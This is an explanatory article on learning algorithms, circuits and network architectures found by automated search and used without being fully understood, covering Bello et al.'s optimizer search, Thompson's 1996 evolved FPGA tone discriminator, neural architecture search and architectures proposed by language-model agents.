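# Learning algorithms designed by machines and accepted without being understood

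## What it means to accept an algorithm on its results

A learning algorithm is the set of rules by which a computer program changes itself in response to data. For most of the history of machine learning, people have written these rules by hand. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have also used programs to search for them. Such a program generates candidate algorithms, tests each one on a task, and keeps the ones that score well. These searches have found formulas for training image classifiers, layouts for neural networks, and methods by which game-playing programs learn from their scores. The result is usually an algorithm and its test score, with no explanation of why the algorithm works. People then have to decide whether the score is reason enough to use it.

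The choice can be quite concrete. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, worked out a method for training neural networks by hand and gave reasons for its parts. Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, had a computer search for alternatives, and one of the formulas it found was

e^g − e^m

where g is the gradient (how steeply the network's error rises as each of its internal numbers increases) and m is a running average of recent gradients. The formula sits in an appendix table with no derivation. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a network that learned by this formula classified 92.5% of the test images correctly. The same network with Adam managed 90.1%.

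Someone who had only those two numbers should probably take the formula, but a little more evidence makes the choice harder. In the paper's main comparison, on the same network and the same images, Adam reaches 92.3%. Bello and colleagues had also tuned Adam's weight decay there (a setting that shrinks the network's numbers slightly at every step), which may explain most of the difference. Shrinking the step size during training, a common practice, has an even larger effect, taking Adam to 93.8% and plain gradient descent to 95.3%. The paper gives no result for the formula under those conditions.

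"Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning" reports more results for two simpler rules from the same search, PowerSign and AddSign. PowerSign multiplies a step by e when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and divides it by e when they don't. AddSign does something similar by addition. With a shrinking step size, both rules roughly tied with plain gradient descent on CIFAR-10. PowerSign beat Adam on a translation system by half a point of BLEU, the usual translation score. Both rules did worse than Adam at predicting English text, but the researchers had first tuned that setup for Adam.

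### Learning procedures and the models they train

A neural network is a large formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. A learning procedure is the rule by which such a system changes itself in response to data or reward. Gradient descent, the simplest one in wide use, takes one line:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss (a measure of error), ∇L for its gradient, and α for the learning rate, a small step size. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The line above is an update rule, the part of a learning procedure that determines how the parameters change at each step. An optimizer is an update rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights.

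For each weight, the optimizer Adam keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by α times the first average divided by the square root of the second. When recent gradients are similar, that ratio is close to plus or minus one and the weight moves by about α. When they keep changing sign, they cancel out in the first average but their squares do not cancel in the second, so the step shrinks. Kingma and Ba interpret the ratio as a signal-to-noise ratio, with smaller steps when the direction is less certain. They also gave a convergence analysis for convex problems, in which every local minimum is a global minimum, but they acknowledge that it does not apply to neural networks, which are not convex.

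A training procedure such as Adam fits in a dozen lines, and those lines are the same for a spam filter and a language model. The procedure produces the model, which is the millions or billions of numbers that people then put to use. A model can be tested by checking whether it does its job. Testing a procedure is a much broader task, because it means checking whether the procedure will produce good models for jobs that nobody has tried yet.

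### Search on two levels

In this field, search means an automatic process that generates candidate procedures, scores them and keeps the better ones. The search must train a model with an update rule before it can score the rule, so it needs two loops, one inside the other.

In the experiment by Bello and colleagues, the outer loop was a small neural network that wrote formulas from a list of ingredients such as gradients, running averages, signs and exponentials. Different lists allowed between a million and a hundred billion formulas. The inner loop tried each formula at seven learning rates, for one pass each over 10,000 images. It then used the best rate to train a fresh two-layer network for five passes and measured that network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The outer network received this accuracy as a reward, which made it more likely to write formulas similar to those that scored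 well. Testing one formula took less than ten minutes, and a whole search usually settled within a day.

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, state the goal of such a search exactly. Write η for the update rule. The best rule is

η* = arg max over η of E_task E_θ₀ [ G ]

where E means an average, taken first over the starting parameters θ₀ and then over the tasks, and G is the reward that the model goes on to earn once η has finished training it. In words: pick the rule whose trained models do best on average. Their rule was a neural network with adjustable numbers of its own, so the outer loop could improve it by gradients too. That is meta-training, search in which the learning procedure is itself trained, by measuring how well its models perform. Nothing in the objective rewards a rule for being simple or for making sense, and nothing in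 it concerns tasks outside the average.

Accepting an algorithm on its results therefore means relying on the evaluator, the program or experiment that scores each candidate. Full-size training runs for thousands of candidates would cost far too much, so searches use smaller proxy tasks instead. The search that produced the optimizer Lion, described by Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used proxies that ran within 20 minutes on a single chip, for target tasks that could be more than 10,000 times larger. According to the survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), whether a rule still works on the larger tasks depends on whether the small ones share their scale and gradient statistics.

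The remedy is to test the winners on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search. Translation was a held-out task for PowerSign. CIFAR-10 was only partly held out, since the larger network was new but the images were not. More recent searches include this step. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to propose optimizers and short training runs to sort them, but it bases the final choice on long runs, because short runs can favour candidates that are brittle or use a lot of memory.

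### Four things called understanding

People who say that nobody understands a discovered rule may mean that nobody can read its steps, explain why it works, predict where it will fail, or say what kind of model it produces.

Anyone can read e^g − e^m and compute it on a pocket calculator, but reading it mostly makes it more puzzling. For small numbers e^x is close to 1 + x, so the formula comes to roughly g − m, the gradient minus its recent average. If the gradient held steady, the two terms would cancel and the weights would stop moving, however large the error. The network learned anyway, and the formula's readable steps don't explain why. The published accuracy figures don't show how the formula would perform on other tasks or what sort of classifier it produced.

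*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what researchers mean by a transparent model, names both sides of this split. A system is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time. It has algorithmic transparency if, for instance, someone can prove that training will converge even on unseen data. The odd formula is simulatable but lacks algorithmic transparency. On the essay's account, the same is true of deep learning optimizers in general: "we do not understand how they work".

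Adam is a good test of that remark because researchers have studied it for over a decade. In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tried to refute the leading explanations of why Adam beats SGD, carefully tuning both optimizers each time. One explanation is that the gap comes from attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to each other. When they replaced attention with another kind of layer, SGD's final loss was still about 10% higher than Adam's, compared with 8% higher with attention. Another explanation is that some words occur much more often than others, but Adam also beat SGD on DNA sequences, whose five symbols occur about equally often. On a large image collection, a transformer could do better with SGD. They conclude that no single factor explains the gap. Kingma and Ba's rationale correctly describes what Adam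 does to a step, but it falls short of explaining why such steps train language models well.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, for a fixed number of training examples, SGD tends to do better when each step uses a small batch and Adam when it uses a large one. The crossover comes at much larger batches for images than for other data. An engineer can use this pattern without knowing what causes it, but someone still has to measure the crossover point because it varies with the data and the network.

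The last sense of understanding gets the least attention. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network with three optimizers to forecast how much share prices would swing. The average errors were statistically indistinguishable in 59 of 66 pairwise comparisons, but the forecasts themselves differed. In eleven of twelve comparisons with the same starting weights and data order, changing the optimizer altered the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning the same one. Portfolios built by ranking shares on these forecasts had similar risk-adjusted returns but quite different rates of trading. This is close to a best case for finding such differences, because share prices are noisy and many different models fit them equally well.

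In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) taught small networks to recognise handwritten digits two classes at a time. Networks trained with Adam forgot the earlier digits much faster than networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of how weights interact. The experiments are small, and the paper likens them to thought experiments, but they bear directly on the search for learning algorithms. If two rules produce equally accurate models that differ in other ways, an evaluator that measures only accuracy gives both rules the same score, and the search has no basis for choosing between them.

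### Three forms and two layers

How much of this understanding people can gain depends partly on the form of the algorithm. It may be a short program or formula, or a physical circuit whose behaviour can depend on the particular piece of silicon it runs on. It may also be a neural network, in which case the "rule" is a large set of numbers and even the first kind of understanding is mostly unavailable.

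In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding procedures for reinforcement learning, which is learning driven by reward. They subjectively rated code written by a language model as easy to interpret, and formulas fitted to imitate a network as middling, because the formulas contained many unexplained constants. They described the networks themselves as "almost completely uninterpretable". But in one test, with an optimizer that takes many inputs, the code and the formulas both failed badly, and Goldie and colleagues judge networks the most scalable form.

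When one neural network trains another, there are two layers of opacity: how the learning rule turns experience into changes to the model, and how the finished model turns inputs into outputs. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not or cannot know its relevant steps. Either layer can occur alone. When Adam trains a language model, people can read the rule but not the model it produces. The reverse happened in the small grid worlds where Oh and colleagues meta-trained their rule. Most of the learners there were tables that a person can inspect entry by entry, but the rule that filled them in was a neural network with some 200,000 parameters, by Goldie and colleagues' count.

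Looking inside a trained model addresses only the second layer. This is a serious limit because, unlike a defect in a single model, a defect in the learning rule can recur in everything the rule trains, including models for purposes that did not exist when somebody tested the rule.

### Hand-designed methods without explanations

Using only methods designed by people would not guarantee that we understand them, because many of those also went into use unexplained. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed a layer for language models in which one set of signals multiplies, or gates, another. The layer improved test scores, and the paper's only explanation was to "attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Such layers are now common in open language models. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the reasons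 as unclear, but offers the partial explanation that gating evens out how quickly a network learns different patterns in its data, so training converges faster. The proof covers two-layer networks with random inputs, which are very different from language models.

Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, was introduced with the explanation that it stops the inputs of each layer from drifting as earlier layers change. The method was already a standard part of deep learning by 2018, when *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* found no apparent link between that drift and the gain in performance, and argued that the method smooths the error surface instead.

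Designed and discovered methods still differ, though partly in degree. A search that scores thousands of candidates on a noisy test will tend to select one that was lucky as well as good, so that candidate's score overstates how well it will do on the next test. Human researchers also try many ideas and publish the ones that work, but seldom at that rate.

A designer's reasons can also shape a rule's properties, even when they don't explain its success. Kingma and Ba wanted Adam to take bounded steps, and algebra guarantees that with its default settings no weight moves by as much as eight times the learning rate in one step, on any task. The formula e^g − e^m, where g is a weight's gradient and m is the gradient's running average, has no such limit. If g is 10 and m is near zero, the update is about 22,000 times the learning rate. Gradients that large may never have come up on CIFAR-10.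 Adam is the safer choice for an unfamiliar task. Changing that would take runs on held-out tasks, at realistic size and with both rules equally well tuned, and Bello and colleagues report none for this formula.

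## A circuit evolved on a chip in 1996

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer evolve an electronic circuit that could tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but at first he couldn't explain how. It is a fixed device found by a search, not a learning procedure, because it never changes in response to its input. Thompson tested the circuit outside the conditions of the search and took it apart, while Bello and colleagues did not report doing either with the formula e^g − e^m. Thompson (1996) describes the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

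### The chip and the task

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a user can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, has a 64 × 64 grid of small units called cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, combines them by a simple logical rule and passes signals on. The search could use only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output in fixed places. A string of 1,800 bits, the genotype, set the wiring and the rule of all 100 cells. There are more than 10^541 such strings, and none of them could damage the chip.

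The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, both supplied as square waves, which alternate between two voltages. Ideally, its output would stay at 5 volts for one tone and at zero for the other. A human designer would normally use a clock and count its ticks between wave peaks (Davidson, 1997, *Creatures from primordial silicon*, New Scientist). Thompson supplied no clock and no parts outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

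The search was a genetic algorithm, a program loosely modelled on natural selection. It started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the chip and scored the resulting circuit. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program bred the other 49 from parents it picked at random, favouring high scorers. It often spliced two parents together, and it flipped two or three bits per string on average. Thompson ran every candidate on the real chip because he wanted the search to be able to use any physical behaviour of the silicon, including behaviour that a simulation would leave out.

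### Scoring circuits that don't work yet

To score a circuit, the equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

fitness = | k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀ | / 10

where S₁ is the total for the five 1 kHz bursts, S₁₀ is the total for the five 10 kHz bursts, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. In words, a circuit scored well if its average output during one tone was very different from its average output during the other.

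Earlier experiments, in which the evaluator recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a digital 1 from a digital 0, had failed. None of the initial random circuits could do any part of the task, so the score had to register very small improvements. An average voltage can register them because it can shift by a few hundredths of a volt.

Thompson adjusted the constants k₁ and k₂ until a circuit that copies its input to its output scored zero. With both constants equal to one, such a circuit should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But the measuring equipment read the two frequencies slightly differently, so copying circuits scored slightly above zero and the search got stuck on them. Thompson's final values are within one per cent of each other.

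### From generation 0 to generation 4,100

The best circuit of each generation changed as follows.

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 volts | constant 5 volts |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | mostly high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steadily high | roughly a copy of the input |
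| 1,400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | low | high |

Rare spikes still interrupted the output at generation 3,500. They disappeared around generation 4,100, and the output did not visibly change over the next thousand generations. The run took two to three weeks, at about five seconds per test, while Thompson worked on something else.

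Between generations 1,400 and 2,800 the two outputs swapped. The score didn't depend on which tone got the high voltage, so the swap didn't affect it. The strange waveforms in the middle of the run are a better clue to how the circuits worked. The chip's makers intended its cells to work as logic gates, which are either on or off, but the transistors in a gate can also take values in between. The search did not require the cells to behave digitally, and they didn't do so for long stretches of the run.

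### Taking the circuit apart

The final circuit was a tangle of feedback loops. To find out which parts mattered, Thompson first removed every cell and wire that had no path to the output. About half remained.

He then looked for cells he could clamp, meaning hold at a constant 0 or 1, without harming the circuit. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and ran a longer version of the scoring test. It kept the clamp only if the score didn't drop. This method went wrong in the top-left corner, where clamping any one cell did too little damage for the test to detect, but clamping all of them did noticeable damage. For these cells Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes. He ended up with 32 working cells.

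Some of the cells that Thompson couldn't clamp without affecting the circuit, shaded grey in his diagram, had no route to the output. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had a small effect, causing stray pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Two working connections ran through a grey cell at the bottom right, but the result of its own logical rule wasn't passed to any other cell. Holding that result constant still degraded the circuit severely. Thompson inferred that the grey cells acted on their immediate neighbours by some means other than the normal wiring. He suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not settle on either.

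Popular accounts have exaggerated how strange this was. Davidson wrote that the circuit had 32 essential cells plus five unconnected ones, and that it stopped working when Thompson disconnected those five. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives the total as 37 and says that disabling any one of the five destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. The paper reports severe damage for only one grey cell. Its figure of 32 is most naturally read as including the grey cells, as Taubes counted them in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*.

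The claims about efficiency have grown as well. Davidson writes that the circuit has less than a tenth of the components a human designer would have used. The paper claims only that the circuit probably takes up much less silicon than a designed one would, and it includes no designed circuit for comparison.

### How much the later analysis explained

"But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works," Thompson told Davidson in 1997. By 1999 he and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, had worked out most of the mechanism, but accounts of the circuit still usually end with the 1997 remark.

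The work was slow, partly because test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA, as Layzell (1998) points out in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*. They brought internal signals out to a pin one at a time, which sometimes stopped the circuit from working. They also measured its power consumption, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips, and examined its ancestors from earlier in the run.

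They found that the circuit measures how long the input stays high. The input is a square wave that is high for half of each cycle, or 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one. When the input goes high, the main feedback loops shut down within about 20 nanoseconds, and the circuit stays inactive until the input falls. One part of the circuit then starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. Two other parts turn that difference into a steady output, all within 200 nanoseconds.

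The grey cells all lie on or beside the path that carries signals from the oscillating part to the other two, and the delays along that path are critical. When Thompson and Layzell varied those delays in simulation, the effect was similar to that of disturbing the grey cells, so the cells seem to fine-tune the timing. Damn Interesting's claim that they most likely exert their influence through magnetic fields is at best a guess.

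One step remained unexplained. Nothing in the circuit appears to change while the input is high, yet its state afterwards depends on how long the input was high. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during this time, and a detector for very short stray pulses found none. Neither the simulation nor the copy made from separate chips distinguished the tones, so the effect must come from some physical property of the FPGA. Thompson and Layzell ruled out self-heating. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance, a place where charge collects, slowly fills or drains while the input is high.

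Even this incomplete explanation was useful. An engineer would worry that a circuit full of feedback loops might run well for months and then suddenly misbehave, and no five-second test could rule that out. The analysis showed that, whatever the capacitance was, every high phase of the input forces the whole circuit back into the same stable logic state, so it is very unlikely to drift slowly into new behaviour.

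### Other parts of the chip, other temperatures

No two patches of silicon have exactly the same delays, so Thompson expected the circuit to depend on its location. He loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit from the old region scored about 7% worse in the new one. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance.

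He also varied the temperature. During the search the chip had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and over that range the finished circuit worked perfectly. Any tone above 4.5 kHz gave a steady 5 volts and any tone below 1.6 kHz a steady zero, which left some margin for the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones. Heating or cooling the chip shifted those limits, because the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, which depends on temperature. At 43.0°C, with a 60-watt bulb next to the chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to zero for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time.

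Taubes overstated the tone discriminator's fragility in writing that Thompson's circuits wouldn't work after a change of a few degrees, or on another chip of the same type. The 1996 paper covers only moving the circuit within one chip, and Thompson and Layzell later found that its performance was degraded on a second chip. Still, a part that sometimes gives the wrong answer in warm conditions would be unusable in most products.

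A perfect score meant only that the circuit worked in one corner of one chip, at the temperatures of one laboratory over two or three weeks. Nobody had chosen those conditions as requirements, and they appear in neither the 1,800 bits nor the scoring formula, but the search had no way to separate them from the task. Searches for software can fail similarly through meta-overfitting, in which a procedure gets better on the tasks used in the search and worse on others.

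### Conditions that nobody listed

An evolved circuit can also depend on conditions that are less obvious to check than temperature. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes another experiment, which aimed to produce a circuit that would oscillate at a chosen frequency. The search produced one that generated no oscillation of its own. It picked up the hum radiated by a nearby computer and passed it on to the oscilloscope. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* presents circuits' ability to use features of their surroundings that no experimenter has specified as an advantage of testing on real hardware. But it also makes this circuit hard to rely on, because the computer might be switched off.

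As a remedy, Thompson planned to score each candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. Taubes later found him working with five chips from different factories, some of them the equivalent of factory seconds. Thompson thought varied testing had a good chance of producing robust circuits, but he did not promise it because no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

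Research of this kind nearly stopped soon afterwards. Xilinx discontinued the chip, and manufacturers began keeping the format of their configuration files secret. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes this as the main cause, though other researchers have blamed slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. After outsiders decoded the configuration format of a newer chip, Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator on it and copied the result to three more chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. The oscillator transferred less well than Thompson's circuit, but it was also cruder, and its frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz on its original chip. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation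 of a Modern FPGA*, repeated the tone experiment and again evolved a working discriminator.

In 1997, Davidson asked other researchers whether anyone should trust such a device. Inman Harvey, who headed Thompson's research centre, wondered who would guarantee a safety-critical part that nobody understood. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher on computer architecture, was less worried. He said that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either, and that the bug in Intel's Pentium chip came to light only a year after the first chip was made. Both men thought thorough testing under all likely conditions would be enough. Marchal said that if a fault turned up, one could include it in the score and evolve the circuit again.

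Marchal is right about the testing, but his comparison leaves out the clock. Designers of ordinary chips set the clock slow enough for every component to settle before the next tick, which is why these chips typically work from −20°C to 80°C. This margin of extra time also covers small, unmeasured differences between chips. Thompson's circuit had no such designed margin. Marchal's remedy could add one for temperature, but only someone who already suspected that the computer on the next bench was affecting the circuit would think to include it in the score.

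## Network architectures found by search

In neural architecture search, a program searches for the layout, or architecture, of a neural network, much as Thompson's program searched for a circuit. The architecture specifies which operations the network performs and which outputs feed into which inputs. It affects how quickly and how well a given learning procedure works, but it is not a learning procedure itself, because it stays fixed while an ordinary optimizer sets the weights.

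### From a small graph to a full network

A large network has too many possible layouts to search one connection at a time, so many searches design a small block, called a cell, and copy it. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) describes the cell as a graph. Two of its nodes hold the outputs of the two preceding cells. The intermediate nodes, usually four or five, each take input from two earlier nodes and apply an operation to each input. An output node joins the results. The operations come from a short list that includes convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

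One widely used version has four intermediate nodes and seven options for each connection, which allows about a billion cells. The search usually designs two cells, a normal cell that preserves the size of the image and a reduction cell that shrinks it. It tests candidates in a small network of perhaps eight cells. Researchers then stack copies of the chosen cells into a larger network, often of 20 cells, and train it from scratch.

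A good deal of human design goes into the result. People choose the operations the search can use and the number of nodes, and they usually decide how many times a block is repeated, according to the survey *AutoML* (2019). The idea of repeating a block also comes from successful hand-designed networks.

AmoebaNet was the first evolved image classifier to beat hand-designed ones. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues found it with a genetic algorithm that favoured younger candidates, which made a design less likely to survive on one lucky score (*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, 2018). A large version set a record by correctly classifying 83.9% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

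The wiring of its normal cell is lopsided. Three of the five intermediate nodes take their input only from outside the cell. The other two extend one of those three into a chain, and each also takes a second input directly from outside. Some of the signal therefore passes through one operation and some through three before the output node joins everything. A designer might use parallel branches too, but would normally arrange them in a regular pattern or have a reason for each one. A designer would also probably have spent a lot of time choosing the operations, yet the network learned almost as quickly when Shu and colleagues kept the wiring and replaced the operations at random.

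### Random search as a baseline

An architecture can score well even if the search did little to find it. If most cells in the search space are good, picking some at random and keeping the best may work about as well as searching. Early papers barely tested this. Two methods, ENAS and DARTS, cut the computation needed for a search from thousands of GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) to a few. On images, the ENAS paper compared its result with a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper compared its result with 24.

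Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two versions of random search with a budget similar to that of DARTS. The first, which used early stopping, trained random architectures for one pass through the data, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this up to 300 passes. It evaluated more than 700 architectures on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU-days. The second used one set of weights shared by all possible cells. For each batch of examples, it picked a random cell and updated only the weights that cell used. It then scored thousands of random cells with the shared weights and trained the best from scratch.

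They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The measure for text is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 3.29% | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
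| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| ENAS, as retested for the DARTS paper | 2.91% | 58.6 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |

Most of the advantage over random search disappeared once random search had a fair budget. However, the results for shared weights slightly overstate how well that method performs, because Li and Talwalkar had tuned it and 2.85% was the best of six runs that averaged 2.92%. A second run on text gave a worse result, 56.5. DARTS probably keeps a small lead on images, but the order on text could easily change with another run.

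A version of AmoebaNet had an error of 2.55% on CIFAR-10, lower than that of any architecture found by random search. But its search took 3,150 GPU-days and used a different search space, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from evolution.

Li and Talwalkar also found that ranking architectures after short training runs was unreliable. They ran the DARTS search four times and trained the four winners for longer. The best architecture after 100 passes, with an error of 7.51%, was the worst after 600, and the best after 600 had been third. DARTS searches for only 50 passes. Such results were also difficult to check, because none of twelve papers on new search methods at major conferences supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

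### What the short evaluation rewarded

Shu and colleagues noticed that cells from five different searches had similar shapes, generally wide and shallow. They measured a cell's depth as the number of connections on the longest path from input to output. Its width is roughly the number of intermediate nodes that take their inputs directly from outside the cell, with a node counted in part if only one of its inputs comes from outside. AmoebaNet's cell has a width of 4 and a depth of 4, though a cell of its size could be as wide as 5 and as shallow as 2. The DARTS cell, which has one node fewer, has a width of 3.5 out of a possible 4 and a depth of 3.

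To find out why, they rewired the cells at random and trained the resulting networks on the same images. Wider, shallower cells learned faster and more steadily. At ten times the usual learning rate, one of the deeper variants of the DARTS cell failed to learn. The differences were minor at a tenth of the usual rate.

A simplified cell with only linear operations suggests a reason. Let x be the input and W₁, W₂ and so on the weight matrices of the intermediate nodes. In the widest possible cell, node i computes

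yᵢ = Wᵢ x

and in the narrowest, where every node feeds the next, it computes

yᵢ = Wᵢ Wᵢ₋₁ … W₁ x

In the narrow cell, a change to Wᵢ acts on a signal that all the earlier matrices have stretched. Shu and colleagues proved that the bound on how abruptly the gradient can change is larger there by a factor of λ₁λ₂…λᵢ₋₁, where λⱼ is the largest eigenvalue of Wⱼ (a measure of how much that matrix can stretch a signal). If each eigenvalue were 2, the bound for the fifth node would be 16 times as large. Abrupt changes in the gradient make a step of a given size riskier. A related product appears in the bound on gradient noise. Real cells are not linear, but the plots of error and gradient noise for the trained networks fit this account.

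The searches selected such cells because they evaluated candidates early in training. The AmoebaNet search trained each candidate for only a few passes over the training data, so a cell that learned quickly had an advantage over one that would have ended up more accurate.

Cells that learned faster were not reliably more accurate after full training. Shu and colleagues rewired all five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible and trained them fully. The error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, but rose for all five on Tiny ImageNet, where AmoebaNet's went from 32.22% to 33.16%. On CIFAR-10 it rose for four, but by amounts similar to the variation that Li and Talwalkar saw between repeated runs. Some randomly wired cells were also more accurate than the searched cells they came from, though none of AmoebaNet's 13 random variants beat the original.

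The researchers kept the training run short for convenience, but it became one of the conditions that the architecture suited, like the temperature in Thompson's laboratory. Fast, stable training is useful in itself, and may be enough for someone with a small budget, but a high score after a few passes is weak evidence of how the architecture will perform in a long run. The analysis explains well why the searches chose these cells, but not why the cells classify photographs as accurately as they do.

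### Architectures proposed by language-model agents

Since at least 2023, researchers have used language models to write candidate architectures as code, so the search is no longer limited to a fixed menu of operations. Researchers also use this method to search for other kinds of program. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system called ASI-Arch and used it on linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every word with every earlier word, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with each word. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

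ASI-Arch trained 1,773 candidates with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. About 150 were then tested at 340 million parameters, and Xu and colleagues called 105 of these state of the art. Five finalists were scaled up to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The score during the search was

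fitness = ⅓ [ σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge ]

where the first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet in prediction error and in test results, and σ is a function that flattens out as improvements grow. The third term is a language model's rating of qualities such as elegance, efficiency and novelty. Because of the flattening, the rating had more relative influence later in the search. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage more principled designs. It also means that part of the score went up when a language model liked the code.

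The best finalist beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points across 14 accuracy tests. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests used during the search but only 0.29 on six new ones. Gains this small are hard to interpret. The judge's scale put DeltaNet at 5 points and its human-designed successor, Gated DeltaNet, at 10, yet Gated DeltaNet came out 0.58 points below DeltaNet in the final comparison. The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 16 to 23 gigabytes of memory, compared with DeltaNet's 11. All the models trained on the same amount of text, but with equal computing time DeltaNet could have trained on a fifth to a half more than the finalists.

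No outside group appears to have replicated the result. Xu and colleagues reran the search twice with a newer language model and saw similar progress, but the reruns test the search, not the 105 architectures. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same totals, 1,773 rounds and 105 architectures, so it doesn't count as separate evidence.

The designs are less strange than AmoebaNet's cell. The best ones mostly combine convolutions with gating, a familiar technique whose success is still only partly explained. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the ideas in the top 105 designs, it attributed 48.6% to human papers, 44.8% to the system's earlier experiments and 6.6% to original invention. In *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) regard this kind of narrowness as a weakness, because language models tend to repeat patterns from their training data. However,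 it makes the results easier to interpret. Each candidate also comes with a written motivation, but even a plausible one doesn't establish why the design works.

In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 11 agents spend 24 hours testing candidate architectures with a few million parameters each, then scaled 14 designs up to as many as 3 billion. At 1 billion parameters, the two designs they highlight were 2.4% and 3.8% more accurate than the architecture of Llama 3.2, a widely used open model from Meta.

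*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested only 63 candidates, at 150 million parameters, but gave each the same computing budget, so slower architectures trained on less text. Its sixteen agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different scientific field. The winner, CFDN, adds a second, simpler memory to GDN2, a human design. At each step, the new memory corrects as much of the prediction error as it can, and the original memory corrects the rest.

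The researchers then retrained CFDN at 1.3 billion parameters. It beat GDN2 in every category, but its most impressive gain had shrunk. The search score included a quick test of retrieving facts from a long text, on which CFDN had raised accuracy from 28.9% to 50.0%. On the full test, it raised accuracy from 25.8% to 29.8% at the same size and from 66.9% to 67.3% at the larger size. In common-sense reasoning, CFDN was slightly worse than GDN2 at the small size but almost two points better at the large one. Someone choosing an architecture for a large model could not have predicted either change from the search scores.

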